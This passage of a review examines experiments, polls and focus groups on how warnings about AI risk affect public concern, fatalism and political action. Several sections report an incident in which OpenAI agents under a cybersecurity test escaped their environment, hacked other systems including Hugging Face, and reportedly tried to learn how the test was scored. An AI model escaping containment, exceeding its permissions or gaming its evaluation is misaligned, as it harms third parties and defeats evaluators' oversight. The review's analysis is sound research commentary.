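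The study has the data to check this, because another 718 participants read neutral articles and answered the same questions in the same order. If their confidence in testing fell as much as the Doomsday readers' did, the Doomsday articles were not responsible. But Hou and her colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones.

Even a real drop would not necessarily indicate fatalism. A reader who learns that tests can miss dangerous behavior might give up on AI safety, or might decide that governments should ban the most dangerous systems instead of testing them. The evidence on whether readers became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising because they had just read several pages about catastrophe.

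### Arguments with and without counterarguments

Readers of these warnings mostly saw one side of the debate. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace describes four informal polls that she and Nathan Young ran with about 570 participants in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

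In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who became less worried said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people, in which 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

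It's plausible that the counterarguments caused the reversal, but the evidence comes from comparing different polls, not from randomly assigning people within one. The upward shift in the main poll is also weak. If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 17.

One of the eleven arguments was a control that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It raised estimates less than most of the others, but people found it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut his estimate from 26 percent to zero. People also gave lower estimates when they chose from ranges than when they typed a number or used a slider. Grace calls the polls "small and scrappy," and with about 45 people per argument, the ranking is little more than guesswork.

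Still, given the polls, experiments with one-sided articles probably overstate the lasting effect of warnings about AI, because people who hear one in everyday life will soon hear someone dismiss it. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and became more worried on average, but Soares was there to answer them, whereas the AI Impacts lists included no replies.

### Telling people that it will happen soon

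A campaign might try to make the danger seem more urgent by saying it is close. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested this with 2,440 US adults, using job losses as the threat. One group received no forecast. The others read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace many workers, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

Shorter timelines did not generally make people more concerned about losing their jobs, and they did not raise support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found somewhat more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy preferences. The groups were large enough for the combined comparison to detect a shift of well under a fifth of a standard deviation.

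UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that readers may have found that date more credible than the nearer ones. If so, urgency, like the fear in Roniger's article, can make the message harder to believe.

The participants answered in March 2024, when a forecast for 2026 may have sounded absurd to many of them. A repeat today could turn out differently, since people have now seen AI do much more. The experiment was also about unemployment, and people who expect to lose a job don't necessarily want the same policies as people who fear extinction. Still, it was a well-sized test of the assumption that a nearer threat produces more support for action, and the results did not support it. In the 63-country climate experiment, making the danger feel closer was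 the best way to raise belief, but not the best way to raise policy support.

### Expert warnings and a real incident

Campaigners often rely on experts and executives to make warnings of catastrophe credible. In the AI Impacts polls, the argument from expert opinion did worse than every other argument, including the one about music. A commenter suggested that this was likely because the experts' estimate reassured most participants. The argument gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to human extinction, but participants' own estimates had averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11. Akesson and colleagues' COVID-19 messages had the same problem, because even their higher estimate was lower than most people's guesses.

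Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a similar weakness in warnings from leaders of AI companies. In July 2026, Engagious played groups of liberals and conservatives a script that cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

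For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

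This evidence is suggestive, since it comes from focus groups rather than an experiment. Engagious doesn't report how large the change was, and it rewrote other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, the new version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made skeptics more receptive. The result fits Roniger's finding that credibility matters, and it suggests that a documented event can add more credibility than a famous name.

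The participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Their reservations were mostly about whether rules would work. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and some conservative men worried that no rules would constrain China. More frightening examples would not resolve these doubts about response efficacy.

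In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI, in a post, of "gambling with our lives." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the post drew over 100 million views within days. A nearly identical resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike had drawn 6.1 million in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes the newer post's wider reach to timing, mainly public anger about data centers, and to the fact that claims seem more plausible when they are widely repeated.

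Politicians responded with alarm and calls for action rather than resignation. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell," and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency." But legislators have unusually high efficacy because they can write laws, so their reaction reveals little about how readers without that power respond.

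### Whether warnings about AI produce fatalism

None of these studies shows that warnings about AI make people fatalistic, and none reports a direct measure of fatalism. A few measured something related to efficacy or behavior.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed some of their 10,800 participants five headlines about existential risk. In two of their three experiments, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale, without consistently reducing concern about problems such as bias and misinformation. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and her colleagues gave 1,794 people a short story about an AI harm that featured either an individual victim or statistics. Both kinds of story increased concern, but those about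 individuals did so slightly more.

| Study | Closest measure of efficacy | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Whether regulation would be effective | Intentions only |
| Kestin and Soares | None | None |
| *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* | Whether testing prevents harm | None |
| AI Impacts | None | None |
| Menon and Zhang | None | None |
| Hoes and Gilardi | None | Petition signing, with no result in the main article |
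| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | How controllable the risk felt | None |

Roniger's study has the most relevant evidence, and it counts mildly against fatalism. Readers of the fearful article supported regulation and a pause more than the control group, who had read nothing, and were more willing to learn and talk about the risks. But Roniger does not report in her summary whether they considered regulation less effective than the control group did. A frightening article could lower response efficacy and still raise support through fear, just as viewers of *The Day After* felt less able to prevent a war but more inclined to join antinuclear activities.

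Ward and her colleagues tested whether stories about individuals raised concern by changing how controllable the risk felt, and found that they did not. This doesn't settle whether the stories made people feel helpless, because the study had no comparison group without a story, and most of the stories were about harms such as deepfakes rather than extinction.

Polls also show no sign that alarm has made Americans indifferent to policy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after Coxon's resignation, found that 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and fatalists can support a safety standard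 even if they expect it to fail.

Trust may separate hopeful supporters of regulation from resigned ones. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), people who trusted the government to regulate AI supported regulation more. The researchers read this as a sign that people believe the government can be effective, but the finding is only a correlation.

A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows how easily pollsters could mistake pessimism for fatalism. Half of Americans expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, yet nearly three quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. Many must therefore want rules they don't expect to get. These people are fatalists only if they also think that the rules would make no difference, or that they can do nothing to help bring the rules about.

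## Message tests comparing jobs, children and extinction

Most experiments on warnings about AI tested different descriptions of the same danger, but campaigners also have to decide which danger to mention first. On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare messages about six kinds of harm from AI. Jobs and children ranked highest and human extinction ranked lowest, so the researchers advise campaigners to begin with everyday harms. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 complicate that advice, because an account of a real incident made participants take catastrophe seriously.

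### How respondents ranked 18 messages

The test covered children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, with three messages of similar length on each. People who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to everything, so the researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages from the 18 and asked for the most and least compelling.

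Suppose 100 people see the same four messages. The simplest score for each message is the number of people who found it most compelling minus the number who found it least compelling.

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Inequality | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Extinction | 20 | 50 | −30 |

The scores add up to zero because every question has one winner and one loser.

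Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the test, so chance had little influence on the ranking. Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did well and were about equally effective. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. Respondents often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling.

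Wording affected the results more than chance did. One mental health message, in which a user praised AI as a therapist until it made them doubt reality, accounts for the theme's entire negative score, since the other two averaged zero. With only three messages per theme, a clumsy sentence about extinction could have had a similar effect, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

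According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups.

### What the ranking leaves out

MaxDiff scores are relative, so they can't show whether any message works. Some messages would score below zero even if all 18 made people more willing to write to a representative, and one would rank first even if none did. To find out, the researchers would have needed a control group that saw no message.

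An average score can also hide a committed minority. In the hypothetical example, extinction scores lower than inequality, yet twice as many people find it the most compelling message. If only those people act, the extinction message would produce 20 activists and the inequality message 10. Political campaigns usually depend on a small share of the public, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves recommend concentrating on two politically active groups they identified in an earlier five-country survey. One of them, the "World Guardians," already worries about AI in warfare and wants more regulation. The message test gives rankings by age, gender and similar traits, but not for these two groups.

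The test also did not measure behavior. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the question both as asking which message was most compelling and as asking which would make respondents most likely to act. People can answer these two questions differently, as the argument about music in the AI Impacts polls showed.

The researchers' focus groups suggest that the gap is especially wide for jobs. Participants cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with political action, because many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own jobs. They resemble the survivalists of the 1980s, who stored food instead of campaigning against nuclear weapons. A message about layoffs may therefore rank first in a test but mainly prompt people to sign up for retraining.

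The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which campaign or advise on AI. They may have unintentionally chosen stronger messages for the themes they expected to do best. Seismic's survey had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, and the message test was meant to validate that strategy. The researchers had no obvious reason to make extinction look unpersuasive, since they consider it a serious risk.

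A British experiment also found that reading about extinction made people less willing to act than reading about other harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the randomized, preregistered trial, which the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. On the group's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of 100 suggests that the researchers rescaled the results, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post does not break the signatures down by harm.

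Extinction ranked last in both studies, although they were done in different countries with different methods. Jobs ranked first in Trippenbach and colleagues' study, but it did not test the environment, which was the strongest theme in Britain. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that Social Change Lab also found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, so a theme can evidently rank first for perceived threat without ranking first for action.

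The LessWrong post looks for the same pattern in real protests. It contrasts about 300 people at a London march in February 2026, which it treats as a protest about extinction, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against one data center in Pennsylvania. But marching takes far more effort than signing. According to Transformer, the march was also a joint event with Pull the Plug, a group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Many of the marchers were worried about data centers, water use or their work as artists.

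### Three explanations for the low rank of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence about AI. Existing results do allow a rough check.

Reluctance to think about death does not seem to be the main obstacle for extinction messages. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. If this were the main obstacle, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly, but they did better than messages about inequality, which is a much weaker reminder of death.

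People also seem willing to think about extinction when asked. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without suggesting any answers. Climate change came up in 58 percent of responses, nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in 42 percent, pandemics in 37 percent and AI in only 9 percent. Extinction is equally final whatever causes it, so a fear of death cannot explain why so few people named AI. The survey is only a partial test, since someone may answer a pollster's question and still skip an article on the subject.

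Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year, but most people intuitively guess far less. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this makes scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic. The bias is well established, but it is unlikely to explain this ranking, because respondents were comparing short messages rather than forecasting growth. Menon and Zhang gave their participants a date for transformative AI, so they didn't have to estimate growth, and nearer dates still did not generally make them more concerned. Pandemics also grow exponentially, yet four times as many Britons named them as named AI.

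The last explanation, that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, fits the success of messages about jobs and children better than the other two do. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Google searches for "AI regulation," which stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Parents could easily imagine such a loss. But the press also covered a lawsuit against the chatbot's maker, which alone might have prompted searches about regulation.

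However, personal experience doesn't explain the whole ranking. Respondents aged 65 and over reacted most strongly to messages about jobs, although most people that age have retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. They may have been thinking of relatives or of society in general. But if concern for others counts as personal relevance, the theory no longer explains why extinction came last, since extinction would kill everyone's relatives.

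Disbelief is a simpler explanation. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people considered preventing extinction a priority that deserved far more resources. But the median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at only 5 percent. People with these views don't need to avoid the subject to rank extinction below a harm they expect to happen, even if they agree it would be terrible. A supporter of terror management theory could reply that the low estimate is a defense against fear, and these surveys can't rule that out.

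Low efficacy could also play a part. The LessWrong post suggests that extinction makes people feel powerless because it leaves them no role to play. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure fatalism or response efficacy, so their respondents may have rejected the extinction messages because they didn't believe them or because they couldn't see what to do about the risk. Messages would need better evidence in the first case and a specific demand in the second. *UK Compass*, a June 2026 study that tested five policy messages on British voters, found that the strongest ones named who was responsible, what was at stake and what should be done.

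### A real incident instead of famous names

Engagious used dial tests to measure responses to better evidence. Its August script replaced July's warnings from AI company leaders with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. The firm held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The OpenAI agents responsible had been taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that about 700 of them had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

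Engagious recommends presenting the case for regulation in this order:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the Hugging Face incident, with its escape, hacking and deception.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or to control others, and AI itself threatening humanity.
4. Government action: six policies, on the grounds that AI companies are not taking safety seriously.

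The six policies were:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI companies have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies have to be able to switch off their AI in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centers.

The effect of the break-in story helps to distinguish between explanations for extinction's low rank. If people mainly avoided thinking about death, making catastrophe more real should have put them off. Instead, they took it more seriously, which fits the explanations that they doubted the risk or lacked examples of it. It also fits the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind. Trippenbach and colleagues use this heuristic to explain the reaction to teenage suicides, and it may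 apply equally to a break-in by AI agents.

Films may have helped as well. The August script acknowledged the incident's resemblance to Hollywood films, and participants responded by comparing it to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks this gave them a familiar reference point, though Trippenbach and colleagues worry that *The Terminator* and similar stories make an AI takeover look like fantasy.

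The incident may therefore not be the only reason for the improvement. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't think applied to them, with the claim that it is dehumanizing. People in focus groups also influence one another. The results don't show that current problems have to come first, because Engagious did not compare this sequence with one that opened with the break-in.

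It is also unclear how much the argument about catastrophe adds. Support for the six policies didn't depend on worry about future disasters, so a campaign for only those policies might do just as well by talking about jobs and data centers. The argument about catastrophe could matter more for more demanding measures, such as a pause in development. Most of the conservative men who worried about China wanted a remedy that would work and favored a binding international agreement, which is much harder to achieve than incident reporting.

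Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday harms will eventually reduce catastrophic risks as well. Outrage over chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to mandatory safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which governments could later apply to more dangerous systems. The LessWrong post cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public concern after the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped to produce the act, which covers far more than the content that harmed her.

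Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that lawmakers could just as easily stop at age limits for chatbots. A parent who campaigned for those limits would then have no particular reason to demand tests for loss of control. The researchers therefore urge campaigners to link each everyday harm explicitly to broader rules. The Engagious sequence does this within a single script, but nobody has tested whether people who join a campaign over jobs or children go on to campaign for the broader rules.

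Engagious also tested an opposing script, which promised spectacular gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of its claims, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious itself calls the script's arguments weak, so the warnings have not yet been tested against a good rebuttal. The AI Impacts polls suggest that a good rebuttal could make a considerable difference.

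### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics instead object that speculative warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi tested this distraction hypothesis in three experiments between February and June 2024, two with Americans only and one split between Americans and Britons.

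Participants saw five headlines with opening sentences about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

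Most ratings of immediate harms did not fall when participants read existential headlines, although they should have if the headlines distracted people. In the first experiment, these headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The third experiment found a smaller rise of 0.12, which was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

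One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.051) after adjustment for multiple testing, which was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. The larger third experiment found a change of +0.11 on the same scale, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the earlier drop was probably due to chance.

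This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about present harms. But the critics mainly worry about competition for limited resources such as funding and legislators' time. Survey respondents can rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to address. A forced-choice method like MaxDiff would better test that competition. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, but they base their main conclusion on the separate ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

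The evidence on institutions is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has in some cases grown alongside the discussion of extinction. This is evidence against a strong distraction effect, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one, since attention to bias or deepfakes might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

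Campaigners who follow the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues face the opposite risk, that talk of jobs and children will draw attention away from extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read about immediate harms, and its responses could help show whether this happens, but they focus on the effects of the existential headlines.

### Objections to message testing

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a large study by a UK group in which messages about extinction largely failed, and predicts a flood of warnings about warfare and the environment instead.

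Ng compares this to campaigns against nuclear power. He argues that exaggerated fears held back nuclear plants, so countries burned more fossil fuel and millions of people died early from air pollution. He expects exaggerated fears of AI to lead to similarly harmful laws, and he supports a federal law that would stop states from limiting AI development. Ng has a professional stake in AI development, but his argument doesn't depend on that stake.

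The objection identifies a real weakness, because a misleading message can score as well as a true one on a test that measures only intentions and actions. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab planned to find three to five concerns and framings that would make people more willing to act, and to advise campaigners on using them. It proposed measuring intentions and actions such as signing a petition, but not whether readers ended up with accurate beliefs. The LessWrong post reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the group's trial, which gives campaigners a reason to prefer whatever makes people angriest. The post warns against using this finding to justify whipping up outrage.

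The environmental message scored highest in the British trial, but Ng maintains that the public already thinks data centers do far more damage than they do. If he is right, a group that worries about loss of control could gain supporters by repeating a mistaken belief about a problem it considers secondary. Ng suggests asking whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes whichever concern currently sways people. Trippenbach and colleagues disclosed their strategy by publishing it, but a voter who sees only the message about jobs wouldn't know about it.

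But message testing can also make accurate warnings clearer. A health agency can test a vaccine leaflet for honest reasons, since it may not otherwise notice that readers misunderstand it. A similar problem appeared in the AI Impacts polls, where the argument from expert opinion apparently reassured people. Framing research doesn't have to favor alarm, either. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public.

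A group can choose different words for different audiences and still be honest. The newsletter Ben's Bites summarizes a complaint by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI safety campaigns, that groups had found "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. If a group believes the systems it fears would be both, either phrase describes them honestly. It would be different if the group told one audience that AI would take their jobs and another that it would create jobs.

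Accounts of the Hugging Face incident show how a true story can become less accurate as it spreads. The Impact, a political newsletter, reported that OpenAI's models had gone rogue to steal the answers to a test, whereas METR thought the models were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The simpler version might well do better in a focus group. Campaigners could guard against choosing a less accurate message by having experts check every message before a test and by asking participants factual questions afterwards. They would then drop, for example, a message about data centers that doubled the number of signatures but left readers with a less accurate idea of how much water the centers use.

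## Petitions on AI and jobs in three countries

Messages about job losses ranked first in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, but people in their focus groups rarely connected losing a job with political action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) examined that connection in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* by showing people a political speech about AI and then offering them a real petition. A pessimistic speech made more people want the government to intervene but did not make them detectably more willing to sign.

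### Three speeches and three petitions

The researchers surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly assigned most of them to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, while a control group of 3,304 read nothing.

- Optimistic: AI and automation will raise productivity and create jobs. The speaker promises to promote them.
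- Pessimistic: jobs will disappear, wages will fall and "tech tycoons" will take most of the gains. The speaker promises to protect workers.
- Balanced: the effects are uncertain. The speaker promises to promote the technology and protect workers from it.

Even the pessimistic speech offered a remedy, so it was not a doom message.

Participants then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, and picked any policies they liked from a list of nine. After that, they could choose one of three Change.org petitions or decline. Each petition made the same argument as one of the speeches, often in the same words. The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points.

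| Outcome | Control group | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants policymakers to intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Willing to sign any petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (could be chance) |
| Optimistic petition | 12% | −1.3 (could be chance) | −3.4 | −0.9 (could be chance) |
| Balanced petition | 16% | +0.6 (could be chance) | +1.3 (could be chance) | +0.8 (could be chance) |
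| Pessimistic petition | 17% | −2.3 | −1.4 (could be chance) | +0.9 (could be chance) |

The pessimistic speech also raised by 12.1 percentage points the share of people who mentioned job losses when explaining their view on intervention. But it did little to direct them toward particular policies. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found that people who think AI replaces workers tend to favor taxing and regulating it, but a single speech evidently doesn't produce that full set of views.

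### Whether politicizing AI reduces mobilization

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, which would help explain why party leaders so rarely talk about it. Averaged over the three speeches, willingness to sign fell by about 1.9 points, but the whole decline came from the optimistic and balanced speeches. People who read the pessimistic speech were about four points more willing to sign than people who read either of the others, a statistically significant difference. These results could encourage a politician who wants to restrict AI, since the pessimistic speech increased support for intervention without detectably reducing willingness to sign.

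The optimistic speech reduced signatures mainly on the petition to protect workers, which suggests that reassurance made some people see less need to act. Hornsey and Fielding suspected similar complacency about climate change, but their evidence came from comparing good news with bad news, whereas the comparison here is with people who read nothing.

That comparison also has a weakness, because only people who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before going on. If this extra work alone made them three points less willing to do anything further, the optimistic and balanced speeches had almost no effect of their own, and the pessimistic speech raised willingness by nearly four points. A group that read a speech on an unrelated subject and answered similar questions would have shown whether the extra work mattered.

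The effects looked about twice as large among people who made few mistakes on those questions. The control group didn't answer the questions, so the analysis appears to compare the most careful two thirds of the readers with the entire control group. Careful people may be choosier about what they sign, so this comparison may overstate the effects.

The decline was clear only in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered willingness to sign by 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy the declines ranged from 1.4 to 3.0 points and could be due to chance. The American survey ended just before a presidential election, which might have made people warier of political speeches. But the differences between countries are within the margin of error, so the combined figures are probably more reliable.

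One speech by an unnamed politician that mentions no party or opponent is also a weak way to politicize an issue. If Republicans and Democrats took opposite positions on AI, many voters would have a side to defend and might sign more petitions than they do now.

The pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people out of work. These groups overlap considerably, because the out-of-work group is so large that it must include many retirees. With a dozen subgroups, some of this could be chance, but among people over 65 the increase for the pessimistic petition was 7.7 points, about four times its standard error. It also matches the strong response of older people to job messages in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. In the full sample, the speeches did not detectably increase people's worry about their own jobs.

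### Why the balanced speech raised demand but not signatures

People with almost any opinion about AI can want the government to intervene, but signing a petition means endorsing a particular direction. Suppose a woman expects AI to be good for workers and would have signed the optimistic petition. The balanced speech reminds her that many people could lose their jobs, and she decides that the government should do something. She can no longer sign a petition that dismisses such fears as "misplaced," but she isn't alarmed enough to sign the pessimistic one. The remaining petition asks for "balanced policies," and she may not know what those would be. If so, she signs nothing, even though she now wants the government to intervene.

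The results fit this story fairly well. The balanced speech reduced support for the optimistic petition by more than a quarter and barely increased support for the balanced one. Most people who abandoned the optimistic petition had been optimistic beforehand. But the overall decline in willingness to sign came mainly from people with no clear opinion about AI and jobs. Hearing that the experts' hopes and fears might both be right could have given them a reason not to sign.

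Even among people who wanted intervention, those who had read the balanced speech were 4.5 points less willing to sign than those who had read nothing. The speech had just persuaded more people to want intervention, and these new supporters are probably less eager to sign petitions, so the gap doesn't prove that the speech discouraged committed supporters.

Social Change Lab's British trial suggests that a lack of anger may have contributed. When Battiston and colleagues contacted some participants again about two months later, the balanced text made people less angry and fearful than the other two texts did. But the petitions people actually signed are evidence against this explanation.

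### The gap between saying and signing

Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people did, about 3 percent of the sample and roughly one in 15 of those who had said yes. Signing a petition takes little effort compared with other actions on the ladder of outcomes, and those who said yes had already chosen which one to sign.

Inconvenience may explain much of the gap. The link appeared on the last screen, after several more pages of questions, because the polling company would not allow it earlier. Participants had to leave the survey for another website and sign publicly. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that early signers wouldn't worry about standing out. A far larger share signed in Social Change Lab's trial, so a smaller gap seems possible, although the audience and the request were different.

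The balanced petition received 52 percent of the actual signatures, the pessimistic one 36 percent and the optimistic one 12 percent. But in the control group, slightly more people had said they would sign the pessimistic petition than the balanced one. Supporters of the balanced petition were apparently more likely to follow through, which fits poorly with the theory that people need to be angry to act. One explanation is that people prefer a moderate position when others can see their names. Participants in the later survey also rated the balanced text the most "politically correct."

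In their preregistration, *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), the researchers planned to match signatures to questionnaires by the time of signing, but they report that they could not trace them. It is therefore unknown which speech each of the 320 signers had read, and the conclusions about mobilization rest on what people said they would do. Even perfect matching would hardly have helped, because each speech group probably contained about 75 signers. A drop of 7 or 8 percent, in line with the fall in stated willingness, would amount to five or six signatures.

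Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3 percent of the population would be 6.8 million signatures in the United States alone. This assumes that every American would respond like someone who receives a link to a petition just after completing a paid survey about AI, but most people never get such a prompt.

The effects on policy views were also gone in the follow-up survey of 2,991 people. With about 750 people per group, the margin of error is around five points, so the survey would probably have detected the pessimistic speech's original 6.7-point effect but could easily have missed one half that size. In the meantime, Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had collapsed, and either event could have made participants forget a three-paragraph speech. About half of the participants said they had become more active on the issue or would do so, mostly by talking to family,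 friends and colleagues.

### Expected job losses and trust in democracy

Many people already expect what the pessimistic speech predicted, according to a 37-country survey reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). If that belief made people more politically active, there would probably be a great deal of activism by now.

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analyzed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaces more work than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers adjusted for political views and background.

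They then ran preregistered experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI either eliminates more jobs than it creates or creates more than it eliminates. In both countries, those who read about job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. The preprint describes an earlier American experiment with 400 people that had the same result.

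ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* calls the effect "very large," which would be remarkable for a short text, since most effects in this field are small. But the participants were considering an imagined future, so someone who says that mass layoffs would erode trust in democracy may be making a prediction rather than reporting that she trusts it less today.

The experiments also had no group that read nothing, so the difference could arise partly or entirely because news of job creation encouraged people. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* describes a causal link between this perception and taking less part in political debates. But the experiments measured willingness to engage, and the evidence on actual engagement comes from the European survey, which is correlational.

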